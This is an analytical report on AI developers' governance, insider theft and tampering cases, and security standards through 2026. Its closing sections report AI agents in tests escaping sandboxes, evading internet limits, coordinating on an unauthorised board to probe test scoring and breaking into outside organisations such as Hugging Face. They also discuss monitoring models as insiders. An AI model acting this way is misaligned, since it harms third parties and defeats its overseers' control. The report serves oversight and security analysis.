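Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is both its chief executive and the chair of its board. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he held about 61 per cent of the votes while owning only about an eighth of the company, according to Meta's 2025 filing for its annual meeting. That is close to the combined voting share of Anthropic's founders, but Zuckerberg can vote his alone, even against directors who tried to dismiss him. In October 2026 Meta faced a challenge in Delaware's Court of Chancery to a change in its shares designed to preserve his control, according to The Legal 500.

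Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has shares with ten votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of the votes in 2025, but neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai holds that job, and can therefore lose it if the board or the two founders turn against him. In this respect Google looks more like an ordinary company than Meta does, though the two founders have ultimate control and decide for themselves how closely to oversee it.

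After Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal status, closer to Anthropic's structure. It would have kept the most powerful AI out of a single company's control. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had quietly given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public in a way that concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI's change of status shows that a stated public purpose may do little to constrain a company when one person controls both the company and the votes needed to drop that purpose.

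### Is it safer to keep investors out?

Founders defend these arrangements as protection from shareholders who want a quick return and may push for an early release or sell the company to a less scrupulous buyer. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial results, and called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' argument is serious because a chief executive whom investors can't vote out is freer to accept the cost of a delay.

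But shareholders sometimes ask for more caution, and founders with voting control can overrule them then too. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore those shareholders, and being protected from them didn't make him more careful. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding would run into the same problem, because outside investors can't win a vote at Meta or Anthropic.

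The founders also have financial motives. Anthropic put about 847 million shares, around 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That ratio implies that each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the expected valuation. Even after giving away 80 per cent, a founder would keep about $4 billion. The trustees are the only people in the structure with no financial stake in the decision, which is a reason to be wary of rules that let others overrule them.

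It's also unclear what the founders' share adds as a defence against investors. Delaware law generally requires a company's board to approve a merger or a change to its charter before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust already had a say over most of the board, so outside investors could not have sold Anthropic or rewritten its purpose on their own. The share gives the founders three directors who answer to them and not to the public, and it might help protect the trust if the founders' votes count in an attempt to overrule it. It changes the balance of power between the founders and the trust at least as much as the balance between the founders and outside investors.

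Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued after OpenAI's crisis that companies can't remove the profit motive from AI by setting up an unusual board. He reasoned that investors supply the money and employees hold stock, so both will press for growth whatever the charter says. He returned to the subject in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast discussion of what could make a promise of caution last once it became expensive. The events of November 2023 support his argument about employees better than his argument about investors, since Microsoft and the other investors had no vote and got their way mainly because the staff were ready to leave.

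Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, is a longer test of a body that guards a company's mission without controlling its money. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract created an independent board to protect its social mission, while Unilever controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive. The arrangement survived for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued those sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale. In 2025 the board alleged in court that Unilever had removed the chief executive over the brand's political activism without properly consulting the board. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned that September and said the promised independence was gone.

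Anthropic's trust has more power than Ben & Jerry's board, because it elects directors who can vote on the whole business, and no other company has bought Anthropic. But Ben & Jerry's board kept its formal rights and still had to go to court to use them, while its parent company ran the business. Similarly, if Anthropic's founders and trustees fell out badly, the founders would still be running the company during a lawsuit, which could take a year. An AI developer could release several models in that time.

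### The formal powers compared

The table lists formal powers as of late 2026. It leaves out employees, although they decided the outcome when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who can remove the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | Management, the board, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation can remove the company's directors; its own directors choose their successors |
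| Anthropic | A majority of the board; the trust can count on three of seven votes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or a majority of the board; the trust only where its approval is required | The trust can remove its own directors; the founders decide the other three seats; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg, or the board while he tolerates it | Zuckerberg |
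| Google | Alphabet's board | Management or the board | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| xAI | SpaceX's board in law; Musk in practice | Musk, or SpaceX's board while he tolerates it | Musk in practice |

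## Spying, theft and tampering by staff of AI developers

One engineer can steal an AI developer's secrets even when the board has every formal power over the company. Companies and prosecutors have accused AI developers' staff of stealing files, bugging a meeting room and sabotaging training. By late November 2026, only one of the best-known cases had ended in a criminal conviction, and none is known to have involved an employee taking the weights of a leading model.

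### Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped its chips train AI efficiently. His job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

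Google monitored and logged transfers out of its network. Ding pasted the text into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads still left traces in Google's records, but nobody found them for months.

Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. Google searched his past activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. Security video also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a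 Google building on days when he was in China.

Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer during those three weeks, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had already promised Google that he had kept nothing. Google had accepted his word, although its own records could have shown that it was false.

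The scale of the theft also took time to establish. When prosecutors first charged him, they alleged that he had stolen over 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A year later, they alleged more than 1,000. The trial concerned 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

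In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge had seen no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

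NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison. That was more than the zero to six months that the sentencing guidelines recommended, but far less than the 87 months Peter Williams received for selling Trenchant's hacking tools. Ding is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

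Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see most of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors said that Google restricted the documents to a subset of employees who needed them for their work. Both could be true, because even 1 per cent of the roughly 180,000 employees of Google's parent company would be 1,800 people. The jury didn't accept wide access as a defence to theft, but if access was wide, that would still be a fair criticism of Google's internal controls.

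### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a San Francisco meeting room that executives used. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, but couldn't read its contents because they were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's announcement.

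The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera inside. The FBI says this camera filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI's security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

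Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings and meeting rooms, including each room's capacity and booking times. They also say he asked a chatbot about building a recording device. He had searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and tried to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Investigators said he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and asked about meetings with HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which cites Fortune.

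A member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors have not named, was in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*, this person repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new Saudi AI venture and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan said he would stay until his stock vested. UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* notes that prosecutors do not allege that the royal told him to record anyone or steal anything.

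In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The judge said "There is no spy story" and agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The case had looked more like espionage in October. Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, due to leave a few days after his arrest, and prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and baby to leave the United States. His lawyers replied that he had lived in America for 15 years, was applying for citizenship and had planned the move for family and immigration reasons.

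Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, though his lawyers want a later date.

OpenAI seems to have found the device quickly, but the recording may have been going on for some time by then. At the November hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, and that dozens captured meetings at OpenAI. Two days in one room would be a short time to collect so many. Some could be of meetings he attended, which federal law usually lets a participant record. The prosecutor also said Alfozan had trade secrets on his computer. That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement that there was no evidence of theft, because engineers need some of their employer's secrets to do their jobs.

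OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in an executives' room could capture other information, such as product plans or what the company tells the government, without access to the computers that hold the weights.

American officials spoke about national security in both this case and Ding's. So far, they have failed to prove a link to a foreign government in one case and have not charged such a link in the other. The cases are therefore better evidence that employees can get around a developer's controls than that foreign governments have recruited them. A government could still benefit from what an employee took for his own reasons.

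### Other thefts and leaks

In August 2025 xAI sued one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he took the files in late July, tried to hide this by deleting records, and admitted taking them at a meeting in mid-August. xAI then sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a revised one.

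In the same month, American prosecutors charged three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with stealing files about phone processors and sending some of them to Iran. The allegations resemble Ding's case, although the files were not AI models. One of the engineers allegedly signed a statement in 2023 that she had not shared Google's secrets, after Google's security systems had flagged her. Prosecutors also say that she photographed a computer screen at another company. A photograph does not appear in records of file transfers, so the kind of monitoring that eventually exposed Ding would have missed it.

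An insider can also exploit information without giving it to a rival. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, where people wager on events such as product launches.

Model weights have leaked too, but the known leaks came through outsiders to whom developers had given access, so monitoring staff alone would not have caught them. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that a customer's employee had leaked an older model.

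### Tampering with training and instructions

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for allegedly interfering with colleagues' training runs. The intern worked on a research team and could use the company's shared training computers. According to one widely shared account, he hid harmful code in model files that his colleagues loaded, then joined their meetings to work out what had gone wrong. The sabotage reportedly lasted about two months. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread online, but said the rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

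ByteDance sued him the next month for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. It said he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. The accusation comes from an employer in a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than the verdict against Ding. A few weeks after ByteDance sued, a paper the intern had led won a major prize at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, so screening for talent and experience would probably not have kept him out.

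At xAI, the tampering involved a model's instructions rather than its training. A chatbot receives written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Editing them takes minutes and can affect every answer without changing the model's weights. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

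In the early hours of 14 May, somebody again changed Grok's instructions, this time for the version that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed the same day. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process, but it didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, monitor its answers around the clock and prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

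The review xAI promised resembles the military's two-person rule, but xAI already had a review process in May and someone got around it. Outsiders have only the company's word that the changes were unauthorised. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which is a reason to want better evidence but does not show that he ordered the change.

Both Grok changes were clumsy enough for the public to spot. An insider who made a model slightly less helpful to one company's customers, or slightly more favourable to one politician, might go unnoticed for much longer.

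### Why the cases give no rate

| Case | Strength of the claim | Access held | How it came to light | Time from first known act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Theft proved at trial, under appeal; espionage verdicts overturned | Authorised access to data-centre designs | Google learned of his startup, then searched its records | 19 months |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged; he pleads not guilty | Offices and internal tools, but not the executives' room | Staff found the recorder | Two days for that device, unclear for other recordings |
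| Engineer, xAI | Alleged in a civil suit | Confidential files on Grok | xAI investigated, and says he admitted it | About three weeks |
| Intern, ByteDance | Alleged by the company, which sued | Shared training computers | Training runs kept failing | Reportedly about two months |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Stated by the company only | Ability to change the instructions | Users saw strange answers | Hours |

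These cases can't show how often staff of AI developers steal, spy or tamper, because a case becomes public only if somebody discovers it and a company, a prosecutor or the press then reveals it. Suppose that companies discover half of all serious cases and the public hears about a quarter of those. Five public cases would then imply 40 in total. If companies discovered 90 per cent and the public heard about 80 per cent of those, five public cases would imply only about seven. Nobody outside the companies has good evidence for choosing between these estimates.

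Even a complete count would have to be compared with how many people had access and for how long, and developers don't publish those figures. The table has no cases at Anthropic or Meta, which may have had better controls, better luck or less reason to make cases public.

The insiders' mistakes also contributed to their discovery. Ding spoke at an investor conference, and Alfozan, if the FBI is right, left his identification in a bag with a recorder. An employee who copied only the files he normally used, told no one and stayed in his job would be much harder to catch. As with the CIA's lost hacking tools, the public mostly hears about thefts that ended in publicity or an arrest.

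### Guards, vetting and false applicants

By November 2026 the large developers had begun to hire from intelligence agencies and adopt their methods. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Financial Times. It also kept its private meeting rooms apart from those visitors used. Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching the company's own staff. Meta housed its most advanced AI team in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents needed permission to visit.

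Some of these precautions predated the recorder case. In August 2025, OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security, and a former head of the NSA sat on its board. Yet a year later, one of its executive meeting rooms still had no camera. Experienced recruits may know what to look for, but their former agencies have also lost secrets to their own staff.

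Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that it expected more to do so. The danger is plausible because North Korea has placed many remote workers in American companies under stolen names. In 2025 a judge jailed an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. An employer can reduce this risk by meeting applicants in person and checking their documents.

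Identity checks wouldn't have stopped Ding or Alfozan, who worked under their own names and had worked for other technology companies. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him. Anthropic also warned that foreign states or competitors might put pressure on people after they joined. Monitoring current staff addresses that risk better than a single check at hiring. So does limiting what each person can access, because it doesn't require predicting which employees will betray the company.

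### The cost to research and to foreign staff

AI research grew out of universities, where people publish their methods and argue about them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness inside the company, partly to attract researchers and partly because someone on another team may solve a problem. Tighter limits on access slow this exchange of ideas. The Army and Oppenheimer argued at Los Alamos over the same conflict between secrecy and open discussion.

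OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work. Former employees had long warned that too many people could see too much, so some loss of openness was probably overdue. Rules that stop employees from discussing a model's dangers are harder to justify. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 over their alleged handling of sensitive information. The researchers disputed OpenAI's account and feared that others would become less willing to talk about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner also disputed OpenAI's account of his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, but he said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers.

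A developer could reduce this conflict by letting staff report dangers to a director or regulator who is cleared to see its secrets. That would protect the company's files without making its managers the only people who hear about a problem.

Foreign staff may face much of the suspicion, since the two best-known defendants are Chinese and Saudi. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Several of its cases against scientists collapsed, and the department ended it after critics said it cast suspicion on people of Chinese origin. AI developers could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States.

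American law gives companies less freedom than intelligence agencies to screen their staff. Employers generally can't reject applicants because of their national origin, and most private employers can't use lie detectors to screen them. The CIA and the NSA can require both citizenship and a lie-detector test. The CIA's screening did not stop Joshua Schulte from stealing its hacking tools. A government AI project with the same requirements would have to do without many of the researchers who now build the models.

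## Security standards at AI developers and how they held in 2026

The largest AI developers have published policies for protecting their models from theft and misuse. In 2026, outsiders got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI models built by the two companies broke into other organisations' computers.

### Five levels of attacker

Anthropic and Google refer in their policies to a security scale for model weights drawn up by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attacker it should probably stop.

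| Level | Attackers from outside | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not covered |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Not covered |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and industrial spies | Staff with a grievance, or who work for a rival |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their ordinary operations | Also staff whom those agencies recruit |
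| 5 | The most capable agencies, in their top-priority operations | Also staff recruited for such an operation |

A company at RAND's level 2 may have good passwords, outside security tests and a log of everyone who accesses the weights, but little defence against its own engineers. RAND leaves insiders out of that level and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a company that stops there. At level 3, the company lets fewer people access the weights. They use software that lets them run a model but makes it hard to copy, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

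At level 4, the hardware also limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief with sole use of the connection would need about 230 days to copy them.

Ideas are harder to protect because an engineer can memorize a model's design. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to such know-how, which exists in code, documents and conversations. A spy can sometimes get it from a short chat or a glimpse of a screen.

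RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams and doesn't certify anyone. A developer that claims to have reached level 3 is therefore relying on its own assessment, unless it lets outsiders test the claim.

### What three developers promise

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under new protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they were meant to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal.

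Anthropic had outlined the security measures the previous October. Nobody would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. Employees who needed them would have to give a reason and get approval for temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for thieves and to search its offices regularly for listening devices.

These are sensible precautions against insiders, but in the month Anthropic adopted them, it also narrowed the range of people they had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 it excluded all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders, whoever they worked for. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This definition has little to do with skill, and it covers the employees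 with the best chance of stealing a model. Peter Williams's wide access at Trenchant similarly gave him the best chance of stealing its hacking tools.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could seriously help people make biological weapons or attack computers, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. By RAND's definition, Google's published minimum for a model that could help with a biological weapon gives no assurance against Google's own staff, though Google may well do more than the minimum.

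OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misbehaving models. This is a requirement rather than a claim that the safeguards meet it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who help a foreign intelligence service. The only admission it cites is Anthropic's, from its February 2026 risk report. It quotes nothing similar from Google or OpenAI, but that isn't evidence that their security is better.

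### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first policy, in 2023. It said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic (2026) described the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open. The company now publishes reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals. It grades its own progress towards the goals but doesn't treat them as binding.

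Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates the company's own plans from the protections it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide protections that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

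This argument is reasonable for the race as a whole, but a promise that depends on what rivals do gives every company an excuse to wait for the others. Anthropic has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in its framework in 2025. In April Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can do without a safety policy.

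The change affects security against insiders because Anthropic's toughest standard is now only a recommendation. The standard applies once AI can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Developers should then have security at roughly RAND's level 4, and even malicious staff with the highest access should get little help from the models in causing a catastrophe.

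Anthropic's plan for that stage is less demanding. The company would fund research into much stronger security, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. A search like that might have caught Linwei Ding much sooner at Google. But a company that discovers a theft only after the weights have left can't get them back.

### What a report on insiders would contain

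In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", unlike in the other hazardous industries it reviewed. It recommended giving staff tiered access and setting up a board to oversee decisions about internal use.

That finding is now partly out of date. California has since passed a law that requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and New York has passed a very similar one. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for what a company must do.

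They propose a detailed report, which a company would update every three months, or within 14 days if an important assumption turned out to be wrong. It would cover both models that misbehave and employees who misuse them. For employees, the company would have to present evidence under three headings:

| Question | Evidence the company would give |
|---|---|
| Means: could the model help an employee do much more harm? | Tests of help with weapons or hacking, compared with public models; whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff |
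| Motive: might an employee want to? | Background checks for high-risk jobs; broken security rules; how many people the company has flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity: could an employee do it unnoticed? | The number of people at each level of access; monitoring; actions that need several people's approval; mock attacks by insiders |

Staff at AI developers often have stronger tools than the public. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Employees may also work with "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual safety filters. A disgruntled employee with such a version could do more damage than they could have a few years ago.

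The figures on access would be especially useful because developers don't publish them now. The evidence on motive is harder to interpret, because a company that flagged nobody might have loyal staff or might not be checking for disloyalty.

Delaney and colleagues propose that the part of the reports about insiders go to regulators in confidence, because a public description of the defences could help a thief. This is sensible, but the public would then have to trust regulators to understand the reports and act on them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting alone is not enough.

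### Intruders from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, then its newest model. OpenAI told its staff and board that spring but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI says the hacker saw only channels that were open to the whole company, which would mean that details of GPT-4 had been shared where all staff could read them.

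After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo with some of OpenAI's directors. The memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Aschenbrenner later said the company had reprimanded him over the memo. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal.

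Five people told Reuters that other employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. An intruder might once have struggled to find anything in such a large and complicated repository, but AI can now search it quickly. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models.

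OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, that the shared store does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one source, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. Both accounts could be accurate, since the critics mostly described the past and OpenAI mostly described the present. But moving that many engineers suggests the company thought it had a lot to fix.

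In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron said the researchers reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its shared code. OpenAI thanked them for reporting their findings and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

In late October, Cathedral Systems, another security company, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic records of user accounts, but that doesn't establish how much Cathedral learned about the models.

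The intruders announced both break-ins themselves, which a spy would not have done, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic had noticed before then. Three people with a commercial AI model are also far less capable than the state agencies at the top of RAND's scale. RAND drew up that scale in 2024, and AI has probably made some of the harder attacks possible for weaker attackers since then. None of these intruders is known to have taken model weights, so the weights may have been better protected than the code and conversations.

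### Break-ins by the developers' own models

The most serious known incident of 2026 began inside OpenAI, which was testing AI agents on hacking exercises in a supposedly isolated environment. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and acting on the result. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

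Hugging Face announced publicly on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked. The break-in was an accident in that no person wanted it, though it involved a great deal of deliberate hacking by the agents.

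Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest break-in almost four months after it happened. Hugging Face's announcement two weeks earlier may have prompted Anthropic to look for such incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

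Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

More incidents followed at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that the company's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Officials have since opened several investigations.

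| Incident | Who brought it to light | Time until the public knew | What the company paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker at OpenAI, early 2023 | The press | More than a year | Nothing known |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to almost four months | Outside hacking tests and riskier training, for several weeks |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | The intruders | Up to about four months | Nothing known |
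| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the attack to its agents | Three days | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | About five days | Training of its most capable models |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | The intruders | Unclear | Nothing known |

Outsiders brought four of the six to light, much as they did with most of the lost hacking tools and escaped pathogens.

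Anthropic paused about six months after withdrawing its 2023 pledge, which is some evidence that a company can stop without a binding promise. But the pledge was meant to stop Anthropic before its models caused harm, and the pauses came after models had reached other people's computers. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Mills also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases in which models did something evaluators would consider a problem. The number comes from unnamed sources. It may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have harmed anyone.

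The total also depends on how much a company tests. In one experiment, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't finish its task without escaping its sandbox, it tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, a company would expect to record about 15,000 attempts in a million runs but only one or two in a hundred.

### Treating a model as an insider

An AI agent that works inside a company has passwords, permissions and access to files, much like an employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should apply their precautions against insiders to AI models too. The paper addresses American government agencies and contractors, which now run models on classified networks, but its argument applies at least as well to the companies that build the models.

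Under the government's usual definition of insider risk, an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that does harm, intentionally or not. An AI model can meet both conditions. But most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a programme that monitors staff may not cover models.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend three measures. An agency should first test whether a model would abuse its access, in conditions like those it will be used in. It should then monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions. Finally, it should add controls that limit the damage if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring. They also recommend that agencies decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, as they do for people with security clearances.

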